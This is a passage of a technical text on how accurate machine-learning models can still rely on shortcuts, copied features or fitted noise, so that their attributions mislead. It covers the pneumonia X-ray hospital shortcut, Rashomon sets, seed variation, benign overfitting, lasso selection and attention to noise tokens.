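*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a shortcut of this kind in chest X-rays. The study's 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

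A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on the Indiana images. But when the NIH and Mount Sinai test images were scored separately, its AUC was much lower than on the pooled set, at 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai.

This is possible because the AUC is calculated over pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. With these disease rates, in nearly three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking the images by hospital alone.

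A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Its heatmaps often highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, however. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. If a model used a shortcut spread over the whole image, including the lungs, its heatmap might not highlight any area that looked suspicious.

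A network can recognise the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia network used that ability. In another experiment, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC on Indiana |
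|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on test images from the hospitals it was trained on. The gap between these internal scores and the Indiana scores was significant in every unbalanced set and absent in the balanced one. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 could partly be chance. The internal scores are much more precise, and they are enough to show that the network was exploiting the difference between hospitals.

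A network's features can reveal which hospital an image came from even when most of their disease signal does not depend on the hospital. The 2026 review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a pathology experiment on UNI, a large network that turns tissue images into general-purpose features. Those features identified the hospital with an AUC of 0.948. Suppressing the hospital information reduced that AUC to 0.579, but reduced the AUC for the disease only from 0.982 to 0.961.

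A model can also use features that identify individual patients as a shortcut. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* reports AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for 15 diseases on an internal test, but only 64.7% accuracy on 68 cases in a clinic. The researchers had split the data by image, so photographs of the same patient could fall in both the training and test sets. When they split it by patient, the mean AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934, and the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. The new split also changed the mix of diseases, which may explain some of the drop. The clinic result has other causes as well, since half the patients there had healthy eyes, compared with about a fifth of the internal test images.

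### Two identical features

In all these cases the model gains accuracy from the shortcut. A test set can also fail to show which features a model uses when using one feature instead of another doesn't change its accuracy.

Let x₁ and x₂ be exact copies of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be their common value plus noise with variance 1. Consider the models

a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

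for different values of a. Since x₁ = x₂, each of them returns that common value, so they all make the same predictions and have the same average squared error of 1. Yet the model with a = 1 uses only x₁, and the model with a = 0 uses only x₂. With a = 3, the weights are 3 and −2, and an accurate attribution would show x₂ lowering the prediction whenever x₁ raises it. No amount of test data could help us choose between these models, provided that the features remain copies.

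The data don't determine a, so in ordinary gradient descent it depends on the starting weights. Each step adjusts each weight in proportion to its input. Because the two inputs are identical, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If they start at 0.8 and −0.2, their difference stays at 1 while their sum moves to 1, so training ends with weights of 1 and 0. If they start at −0.2 and 0.8, it ends with 0 and 1. Two runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, can therefore put all the weight on different features.

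A penalty on large weights can remove some of the ambiguity. Penalising the squares of the weights favours a = ½, but penalising their absolute values does not distinguish between values of a from 0 to 1, because |a| + |1 − a| equals 1 for all of them.

### The set of nearly equally accurate models

Datasets rarely contain exact copies of a feature, but they often contain near-copies, and when there are many features, models can combine them in many different ways and still predict about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

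Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn this into a measurement. They start with a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model that predicts well. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's, where the analyst chooses ε. For each model in the set, they define its reliance on a feature as

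expected loss with the feature scrambled ÷ expected loss with the feature intact.

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature does not change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set.

For the two copies, scrambling x₁ while leaving x₂ alone raises the average squared error from 1 to 1 + 2a². The reliance on x₁ is therefore 1 if a = 0, 1.5 if a = ½, and 3 if a = 1. If we allow only values of a between 0 and 1, the model class reliance runs from 1 to 3 for each feature, so an accurate model may ignore x₁ or depend on it completely.

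A narrower range can be informative. If even the highest reliance in the set is small, no accurate model in the class depends much on the feature, and if the lowest is well above 1, they all do. Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, which US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They fitted their own models to predict COMPAS scores in one Florida county and found that race, sex and their likely proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that some accurate model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

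A wide range, on the other hand, does not show what any particular model does. The range can also be hard to calculate, and Fisher and colleagues describe this as an open problem for neural networks. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that Rashomon sets are hard to compute for all but simple model classes, and that existing importance measures based on them are unstable.

### Retraining with a new seed

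D'Amour and colleagues approached the same problem by retraining models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. A defect caused by underspecification should vary from run to run while the test score stays the same, whereas a structural defect should appear in every run because the data favour it.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated ones.

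An experiment with language models tested more directly which features a model uses, by measuring reliance on gender stereotypes. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, a language model, from different random seeds, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 resulting models correlated strongly with human judgments, at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", did the same for other professions, and correlated these preferences with the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, and it was only weakly related to accuracy. A model could therefore be accurate without relying strongly on gender, but the training procedure did not prevent models from relying on it.

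Neighbouring variants in the genome tend to occur together, so models that use different variants can score similarly on a test set. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure from British records, each using a different set of variants, with one from each correlated cluster. The models had similar errors on held-out British participants, but their errors varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' errors on the two groups was only 0.135. Because the models use different variants, even a correct list of the variants behind a prediction depends on an almost arbitrary choice of which variant represents each cluster.

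Analysts can check an explanation by retraining the model and seeing whether the explanation changes. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes under reasonable alterations to the model or the data. But an explanation that stays the same is not necessarily about the right feature. In the scanner mark example, every successfully trained model would use the mark.

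### Same labels, unrelated gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that agreement on labels places almost no constraint on gradients. Their result applies to any classifier that labels an input by whether its score is above or below zero, and to any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function g. A second classifier always exists that gives every input the same label as the first, but whose gradient equals the gradient of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

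The proof builds the second classifier from g. It divides the inputs into regions, each with a single label, and adds a constant to g in each region that is large enough to put the whole region on the correct side of zero. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so only the joins between regions need special treatment.

Suppose the label is positive when x₁ > 0 and negative otherwise. One classifier uses x₁ itself as its score. Another uses 1 + ½ sin x₂ when x₁ is positive and −1 + ½ sin x₂ when it is negative, with a steep join near zero. Since ½ sin x₂ never exceeds ½ in size, it cannot change the score's sign, and the two classifiers always predict the same label. But away from the join, the gradient of the second classifier's score is zero for x₁ and usually nonzero for x₂. A gradient map would highlight only x₂, although the label depends only on x₁. The map correctly shows how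 small input changes affect the score, but not what determines the label.

The theorem concerns labels, not scores. The two classifiers could have quite different validation losses, since the loss depends on their confidence. Two models that give identical scores throughout a region of inputs must have the same gradients there. But real data may occupy only a thin slice of the possible inputs, just as the two copied features always lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Two models can then give identical scores on every real case and still have different gradients.

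The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. To measure how often it does, Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, varying the seed, and compared different networks' gradients for the same input. The results depended heavily on the dataset. On Adult, a set of census records, two networks shared on average about four of their five most important features. On German Credit, a set of loan applicants, they shared little more than one. Two different applicants under the same network shared almost as many top features, exactly one on average.

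German Credit is an extreme case, with only 800 rows. The networks had similar accuracy, but for 57% of the test applicants, at least two of the 24 networks compared predicted different labels. Some of the disagreement between explanations therefore reflects disagreement between predictions. The attributions became steadily more consistent as the researchers averaged more networks.

### New seeds in genetics and cell biology

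Scientists who use attributions to look for genes or molecules have run into the same problem. In *Deep interpretability for GWAS*, Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 people and 10,000 genetic variants, ten of which affected a trait. They trained a network to predict the trait and ranked the variants with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to an input with its response to a reference input, here the average genotype. In every setting they tried, the ten top-ranked variants included, on average, 64% to 70% of the ten that affected the trait.

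Sharma and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same data with different seeds, and the two runs identified different numbers of true variants. They attribute this to the correlations between variants and recommend checking any interpretation over several seeds. They describe the validation losses, 0.25 and 0.31, as comparable, but the second is about a quarter higher, so this pair is weak evidence about models that predict equally well.

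In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) studied networks that combine measurements of several kinds of molecules, such as proteins and metabolites, from human lung cells infected with influenza. They retrained each network ten times and ranked the molecules with an approximation to Shapley values. Molecules with the best average ranks mostly stayed in the upper part of the list, but some fell to the middle in individual runs. Others usually ranked low but occasionally ranked high. A biologist who trained the network only once might choose one of this second group for a follow-up experiment.

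In a separate experiment on one of the same datasets, networks of various sizes all classified held-out samples perfectly as infected or uninfected cells. The dataset had only 60 samples, so a perfect score could not distinguish between good models. Claborne and colleagues then kept only the top 10% of molecules from each network and trained a random forest on those. The scores remained high, and between half and three quarters of them were still perfect, depending on how the network combined its inputs. Many small sets of molecules evidently contain enough information for this task, as we would expect if networks can use any of several near-copies. Fitted noise can also make rankings unstable, and these experiments do not separate the two causes.

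### Test data from another source

One could object that this applies only to test data from the same source as the training data. Zech and colleagues discovered a problem by testing on data from Indiana, so perhaps people should always test models on data from another source.

Testing a model on data from another source exposes shortcuts whose connection with the label changes between sources, such as scanner marks, text on the image and differences in disease rates between hospitals. According to *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for a prostate-biopsy system, the results will be too optimistic if the validation data share the training data's link between scanner and diagnosis. If they don't, a model that relies on the link will do badly.

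An outside test favours the better classifier only if the shortcut becomes unreliable enough in the new hospital. In the worked example, the first classifier always follows the shortcut, so its accuracy there is the rate at which the shortcut agrees with the label. If that rate is 92%, the first classifier is still more accurate than one using the genuine cue, which is right 90% of the time. The rate would have to fall below 90%, and the genuine cue may also become less reliable in the new hospital, which would lower that threshold.

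A lower score on outside data also does not identify the feature responsible, or even show that the model used a shortcut. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* compared models that detect heart murmurs in sound recordings. Nine deep networks had AUCs between about 0.82 and 0.90 on internal data, but their results on two outside datasets were very different from those AUCs and from each other. A random forest's AUC fell from 0.690 to 0.324 on one of the outside datasets, well below chance, so some relationship it had learned must have reversed, but the score does not show which one. Zech and colleagues note that hospitals also differ in how they select patients and assign labels, and that a model may even do better on outside data than on internal data.

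Some shortcuts work almost everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. A network that detects the tube could score well at many hospitals and then miss emergency patients who have not been treated yet. Zech and colleagues suggest that portable scanners could have a similar effect for pneumonia, because hospitals use them for patients who are too ill to move. They warn that models relying on such features may generalise well and still have little clinical value. Asthma is another example, since any hospital that sends asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care will produce records in which asthma appears protective. To find these shortcuts, researchers have to change the feature itself, such as by editing the tube out of the image, or run experiments with planted shortcuts.

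An outside test also cannot always settle the choice between equally accurate models, because it can separate only those that respond differently to whatever has changed. If two features are copies of each other in the new hospital as well, every model of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ will again make identical predictions there. D'Amour and colleagues ran their language models through about a dozen tests of different weaknesses, such as spelling errors and negation, and found that success on one test was usually a poor guide to success on another.

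## How a model can fit noise without a rise in validation loss

Shortcuts and copied features carry information about the target, but a model can also spread a lot of weight over features that carry none and still predict almost as well as possible. The boosted trees that Molnar and colleagues trained on 20 random features were easy to catch because they predicted worse than simply using the target's average. In other cases, comparing a model's predictions with a baseline like this reveals almost no problem.

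In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked when a linear model can fit every noisy training label exactly and still predict nearly as well as the best linear rule. They call this benign overfitting. The question came from deep learning, where networks had fitted their training images perfectly, including many with deliberately wrong labels, and still predicted the labels of new images reasonably well.

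### A model that fits every label exactly

Suppose a training set has 100 rows with target y = x + ε, where the signal feature x has variance 1 and the label noise ε has standard deviation 0.5. Each row also contains 10,000 noise features, independent of everything else, with standard deviation 0.01. No model can have an expected squared error below 0.25, the variance of ε. Regression on x alone has an expected error of 0.25 + 0.25/100 = 0.2525, because it has to estimate the weight from 100 noisy rows.

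With 10,001 weights and only 100 rows, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels exactly. Bartlett and colleagues study the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where X is the table of features and y the list of labels. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that gradient descent ends at this solution if all the weights start at zero.

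In this example we can find the solution without inverting a matrix. The squares of the noise values in one row add up to about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. If we multiply the noise values of two different rows, feature by feature, the products add up to roughly zero, give or take 0.01. Adding r times one row's noise values to the noise weights therefore raises that row's prediction by r, barely changes the predictions for other rows, and adds about r² to the sum of squared weights.

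The noise features can thus absorb whatever the signal feature leaves unexplained. If the signal feature has weight w, the remainder in row i is yᵢ − wxᵢ, and the sum of all the squared weights is about

w² + Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)².

This is smallest at w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 1), or about 100/101 = 0.99. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights to the squared error, gives the same formula. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) describes the general effect, in which noise in the inputs acts as an extra ridge term. Here it keeps the signal weight close to its true value of 1.

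The remainders are almost entirely label noise, so their squares add up to about 100 × 0.25 = 25. Each noise weight is a sum of 100 remainders, each multiplied by a noise value of about 0.01, so its standard deviation is 0.01 × √25 = 0.05. In a new case, the 10,000 noise features together add an error with variance 10,000 × 0.05² × 0.01² = 0.0025.

| Source of error in a new case | Expected squared error |
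|---|---|
| Label noise that nobody can predict | 0.2500 |
| Error in the signal weight | 0.0025 |
| Weights on the noise features | 0.0025 |
| Total | 0.2550 |

The model has memorised every error in its training labels, and this costs it 1% compared with regression on the signal feature alone.

The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues generalises the last two rows before the total. Up to constant factors, it puts the extra error due to label noise at

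σ²(k/n + n/R).

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, n is the number of rows, and k is the number of directions in which the features vary a lot. R is the effective number of the remaining, weak directions, which is the squared sum of their variances divided by the sum of their squared variances. In the example k = 1 and R = 10,000, so the formula gives 0.25 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.005. Overfitting is benign only if there are many more weak directions than rows, so that each one absorbs very little of the noise. The features' total variance must also be small compared with the number of rows, or the fit will distort the signal.

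### What the attributions show

The signal feature's gradient is its weight, 0.99. The noise features' gradients average about 0.04 in absolute value. Since there are 10,000 noise features, these absolute values add up to about 400, which is over 99% of the total for all features.

Gradient times input accounts for how little the noise features vary. The average size of a normally distributed quantity is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the signal feature contributes about 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79 in an average new case, and each noise feature contributes about 0.04 × 0.008 = 0.00032. Together, the 10,000 noise features contribute 3.2, or 80% of the total of 3.99.

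Regression on the signal feature alone would give all the credit to that feature. The two models have expected losses of 0.2550 and 0.2525, yet one has an attribution that is mostly noise. Researchers have also found networks trained on genomic data that score equally well but differ in the quality of their attributions, though fitted noise is only one possible reason.

### Following the fit through training

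Gradient descent fits the signal about 100 times faster than the noise, because the signal feature's squared values sum to about 100 over the training rows, while each row's noise pattern has a squared length of 1. If we train on half the sum of squared errors with a step size of 0.001, each step removes about 10% of the remaining error in the signal, but only about 0.1% of the label noise still unfitted.

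| Steps | Training error | Expected validation loss | Noise features' share of absolute gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.3745 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.2526 | 28% |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.2529 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.2535 | 72% |
| 5,000 | Almost 0 | 0.2550 | 80% |

By step 100 the model has learned the signal, and validation loss is near its minimum. After that, the noise share climbs from 28% to 80%, while the expected loss rises by 1%.

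Such a rise would be hard to detect with a validation set of 1,000 cases. The standard error of a loss measured on 1,000 cases is about 0.011, more than four times the increase of 0.0025. Comparing the early and late models on the same cases is more precise, because most of the sampling error is common to both. But the standard error of the difference is still about 0.0014, so the expected rise is only 1.7 standard errors.

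Stopping training at the lowest validation loss helps, but not reliably, because the fitted noise slightly improves predictions on some validation sets by chance. For roughly one validation set in six, the loss is lowest only after the noise share has passed 55%.

### Whether the model or the display is at fault

In a new case, about half the noise contributions are positive and half are negative, so they nearly cancel. Their absolute values add up to 3.2, but their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.05, compared with about 1 for the signal's contribution. If we add the noise features' signed scores as one group, the group's share falls from 80% to about 5%. A ranked list of features would also look harmless, with the signal feature usually first, because the largest single noise contribution is only about 0.004.

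All these summaries use the same scores, and each score is correct for its feature. The 80% comes from adding absolute values, which discards the cancellation, so noise produces far less than 80% of a typical prediction.

The sum of the absolute noise contributions also doesn't distinguish new cases from training rows. In a training row, the contributions have to add up to that row's remainder, typically about 0.5, which is ten times their usual sum in a new case. Memorised noise therefore does affect predictions for training rows. But the absolute values still sum to about 3.2, because each of the 10,000 contributions is shifted only very slightly towards the right sign.

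The model does respond to the noise features, so the display is only partly to blame. If a new laboratory's instruments were noisier and these features had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the model's expected error would double to about 0.5, while the error of regression on the signal alone would not change. An adversary could do more damage by moving each noise feature by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. This would raise the output by 4, about as much as moving the signal feature by four standard deviations.

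Ranade and Sahai (2026) prove a more general version of this point in *The Fourth Quadrant*. In their setting, a predictor built from training examples has leftover weights on nuisance features. These weights affect random test cases only through their average squared size, whereas an adversary can line up a disturbance with all of them at once. The test error can therefore become small well before the model becomes hard to attack.

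Their setting has no label noise, so such weights can arise without bad labels. The simplest case has a single training example, with the label 1. Suppose the signal feature has variance 100 and there are 1,000 nuisance features with variance 1. One gradient step of the best size gives a test error of 0.09, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. But on the training example itself, the model predicts 10. The signal contributes 0.9 of this and the nuisance features contribute 9.1, because their weights were set from their values in that example. In a new case, the nuisance contributions add up to only about 0.3 in either direction. An attribution for the training example would therefore give most of the credit to nuisance features, even though the model predicts new cases well.

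### Noise features that lower the loss

Irrelevant features can even improve predictions. In *Getting Better from Worse*, Mentch and Zhou (2020) added columns of random numbers to datasets before bagging, a method that fits decision trees to resampled copies of the data and averages their predictions. In one simulation, with 100 rows and five real features, the target was almost all noise. Adding about 25 random columns was enough for bagging to beat the best-tuned random forest fitted to the real features alone. When the signal was somewhat stronger, adding random columns improved accuracy until there were about 50, after which adding more reduced it.

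The random columns help by shrinking the average effect of the real features. Each split in a tree uses the feature that best separates the training data, and the more random columns there are, the more likely one of them is to be chosen by chance. The real features then appear in fewer trees. If the data are very noisy, this shrinkage prevents more error than it causes. Mentch and Zhou also tried the method on 14 real datasets, adding noise to the targets. They tuned the number of random columns and their correlation with the real features for each dataset, and the method came to outperform ordinary bagging on 12 of them.

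This undermines a common test of whether a feature matters, which is to fit the model with and without it and compare the errors on new data. Mentch and Zhou found that random columns were routinely statistically significant in such tests. Unlike suppressor variables, these columns contain no useful information. They improve a retrained model's predictions only by changing how the trees use the other features. Mentch and Zhou propose a modified test that keeps the false positive rate at its intended level.

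### The Lasso penalty that predicts best

The linear models so far gave some weight to every feature. The lasso, by contrast, sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes it popular for finding out which features matter. It minimises

average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights),

and a larger penalty λ removes more features. Practitioners usually choose the λ that gives the lowest validation loss.

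Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*, prove that choosing the lasso penalty λ for predictive accuracy can select the wrong features. In their example, the target is correlated with only one feature, and all the others are independent noise. As the numbers of rows and features grow, the probability of selecting the wrong set approaches 1, even with the λ that predicts new data best. The resulting model may include many noise features. Even if the number of features stays fixed, the probability of including some noise features doesn't approach 0 as the number of rows grows.

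For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows, one real feature with weight 1, and 100 noise features. The features all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated in the training data, and the label noise again has standard deviation 0.5. The lasso then moves each ordinary regression weight towards zero by a fixed threshold, stopping at zero. A high threshold removes the noise features but also shrinks the real weight, which makes predictions worse.

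| Threshold, in standard errors of a weight | Expected noise features included | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 (best for prediction) | 5 | 0.2515 |
| 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.2530 |

The best threshold for prediction keeps about five noise features alongside the real one. The higher threshold usually keeps only the real feature, but it raises test error by 0.6%. Anyone tuning λ by validation loss would therefore choose the model with the noise features, if the validation set were large enough to detect the difference. With 10,000 noise features and enough rows, the best threshold for prediction would keep about 12 of them.

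Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that, under certain conditions, a penalty larger than the best one for prediction can recover the right features. In practice nobody knows the best penalty for prediction, so analysts estimate it by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts and test on each part a model fitted to the others. Errors in this estimate could conceivably have favoured the correct list of features by chance.

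*Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (Lyu, Tai and colleagues, 2023) rules that out for a wide class of linear models with normally distributed data. It proves that the λ chosen by cross-validation approaches the oracle's as the number of rows grows, so it has the same fault. It also shows that, for finite samples, the probability of a correct list of features is small however many rows there are, if the number of real features is small relative to the logarithm of the total number. In the paper's simulations, the problem also appeared with other algorithms and with data that were not normally distributed. The extended BIC, a criterion that penalizes a model for each feature it includes, did well at finding the right features, especially when there were many to choose from.

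The theorems concern the lasso, so they don't show that cross-validation fails in general. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work by Shao on choosing subsets of features directly, without shrinking the weights. In that setting, cross-validation finds the right subset if it leaves out almost the whole dataset, but fails if it leaves out one row at a time.

If a lasso model has five unnecessary features, its list of non-zero weights still accurately describes the model, because the model does use those features slightly. But a biologist who reads the list as a set of genes that affect a disease would waste effort on most of them, and a lower validation loss would not prevent this.

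### Attention to noise tokens

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process their input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or patches of an image. An attention mechanism gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, where the weights add up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the tokens. People often read these weights as an explanation because they show which parts of the input counted most in that average.

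*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) studies a classifier with a single attention head. Each input contains one signal token, which reveals the true class, and one or more random noise tokens. A small fraction of the training labels are wrong. The paper proves that after two steps of gradient descent, the classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classify nearly all new inputs correctly.

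The classifier does this by shifting its attention to the noise tokens on mislabelled examples, where the signal token conflicts with the label. With two tokens per input, the theorem's conditions imply that the noise token gets at least 97% of the attention on these examples. The guarantee is weaker for correctly labelled examples, where the signal token gets at least an equal share under a slightly stricter assumption.

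A simulation with 200 training examples of two tokens each, 5% of them mislabelled, agreed with the theory. After the first training step, the classifier fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones. After the second, it fitted them all, attending to the signal tokens in correctly labelled examples and the noise tokens in mislabelled ones. With a smaller step size, the same process took about 150 steps.

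Test accuracy stays high because a new input has different noise tokens from the training data. In a space with many dimensions, these are nearly at right angles to the ones the classifier has memorised, just as the rows' noise patterns were to one another in the linear example. They therefore receive little attention, and the signal token determines the output, provided the signal is strong enough. For inputs with two tokens, Magen and colleagues also prove that if the signal is too weak, a classifier that fits the training data with the widest possible margin will misclassify at least one in 16 correctly labelled new inputs.

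In *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) found three outcomes in a similar model when they trained only the attention and kept the final classifier fixed. Their simulations used 20 training examples of eight tokens each, with 20% of the labels wrong.

| Dimensions | Size of the signal | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attention on mislabelled training examples |
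|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 100% | 87% | Can go to irrelevant tokens |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100% | 100% | A token weakly resembling the wrong class |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 100% | The signal token |

The last two models have the same test accuracy but attend to different tokens in the mislabelled training examples. The model with the strongest signal attends to the right token in every example and does not fit the wrong labels. Sakamoto and Sato also prove that in the benign case, the model fits the training data long before it learns to pick out the signal in new inputs.

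What an analyst finds therefore depends on which inputs they choose to explain. If 5% of the labels are wrong, explanations of about five in every 100 randomly chosen training examples may show the model relying on noise, while explanations of new inputs look sensible. Both sets of explanations can be accurate. Explaining training examples may help to find bad labels, but it is a poor guide to how the model will handle new inputs.

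The evidence from real data is mixed. Sakamoto and Sato retrained only the final attention layer of pretrained image and language models, with 10% of the labels wrong. On handwritten digits, the models fitted the training data almost perfectly, and test accuracy rose from 88.5% to 91.4% as the number of training examples grew from 20 to 1,000. On news articles, the models also fitted the training data, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6% as the number of examples, including wrongly labelled ones, increased. On breast scans, the models didn't fully fit the wrong labels. These figures measure loss and accuracy, not which tokens the models attended to.

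### How often overfitting is benign

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that most real networks don't overfit benignly. They classify a training method by what happens to its test error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, and catastrophic if the error grows without bound or, in classification, if the model ends up no better than guessing. It is tempered if the error settles between these extremes, at a finite level worse than the best possible.

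In their experiments, image networks trained until they fitted every label showed tempered overfitting. One group learned to separate animals from vehicles with some of the training labels flipped. More flipped labels led to more test errors, and the extra errors remained as the training set grew. Networks whose training stopped early came close to benign overfitting.

Another experiment tracked a small network as it trained on a target that was always 1 plus noise. At first, training and test loss fell together, and the test loss came close to the best possible value. When the training loss dropped below the variance of the noise, the network had to be fitting noise, and from then on the test loss rose. This overfitting would therefore have been visible in the validation loss.

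Tempered overfitting is harder to notice when few labels are wrong. Mallinar and colleagues observe that in classification, test error rises roughly one for one with the fraction of flipped labels. If 1% of the labels were wrong, fitting them would add about one percentage point to the error on correctly labelled cases, which is easy to miss without an early-stopped model for comparison.

Bartlett and colleagues get a more favourable answer mainly because they consider problems with far more dimensions than rows, while Mallinar and colleagues keep the dimension fixed and add data. Adding data also makes the result less favourable in the worked example. With 5,000 training rows instead of 100, and the same 10,000 noise features, the rows' noise patterns overlap, and the exact fit's expected test error doubles to about 0.5, although regression on the signal alone would now be almost perfect.

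Mallinar and colleagues also estimate how much fitting noise increases error in kernel regression, which predicts a new case from its similarity to the training cases. Very wide networks approximate this method. For a common type of network and data with d dimensions, fitting the noise exactly multiplies the best possible squared error by about 1 + 1/d, a rise of 20% for 5 dimensions and 1% for 100. The formula relies on an approximation from statistical physics that agreed well with their simulations.

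The benign result also depends on the units of measurement. If we standardise all 10,001 features in the worked example to have variance 1, as analysts routinely do, the noise features can absorb errors with much smaller weights. The smallest exact fit then gives the signal feature a weight of about 100/10,100, or 0.01, and its expected test error is 1.24, barely below the 1.25 from always predicting zero. Standardising doesn't change the information in the data. The original version worked because the useful feature happened to vary 100 times as much as the others.

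In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make a related objection to the usual explanation of benign overfitting, which is that training favours the simplest model that fits the data, for example the one with the smallest weights. Classical theory proves that a model chosen from a simple class will perform about as well on new data as on its training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no comparable theorem links an individual model's simplicity to good predictions, so the explanation assumes that the preference for simplicity suits the problem. Bartlett and colleagues leave the extension of their results to deep networks as an open problem, and their assumptions fail even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly.

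## Whether more accurate models have better explanations

In the worked example with 10,000 noise features, a model could spread most of its attribution over noise while its expected loss rose by only 1%. If real networks behave like this, choosing the network with the lowest validation loss will do little to improve the explanations. Biologists have tested this on networks that predict from DNA, because they often train these networks mainly to find out what they have learned.

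Most of these studies count an explanation as good if it highlights the features that matter in the data. A low score can therefore come from either the model or the attribution method, and doesn't necessarily mean low descriptive accuracy.

### DNA with planted motifs

Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off. They bind to short patterns in the DNA, called motifs, which are typically 6 to 20 letters long. A network can learn to predict from a stretch of DNA whether a protein will bind there. An attribution method then gives each letter a score, and biologists look for runs of high scores, which may be motifs.

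Researchers can't check these maps by eye. As Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford (2022) point out in *seqgra*, people can't read DNA the way they can pick out the cat in a photograph. Researchers therefore often use synthetic DNA. They generate random letters, insert known motifs at known positions, and label each sequence according to the motifs it contains. The other positions carry no information about the label, so an ideal map would highlight only the inserted motifs. However, synthetic sequences are simpler than real ones, and Krismer and colleagues warn that findings may not carry over to real DNA.

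### 327 accurate networks

*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) used 20,000 synthetic sequences of 200 letters each. Sequences in the positive class contained at least three motifs from a core set of five. The other sequences contained motifs from a larger set that included 50 additional motifs.

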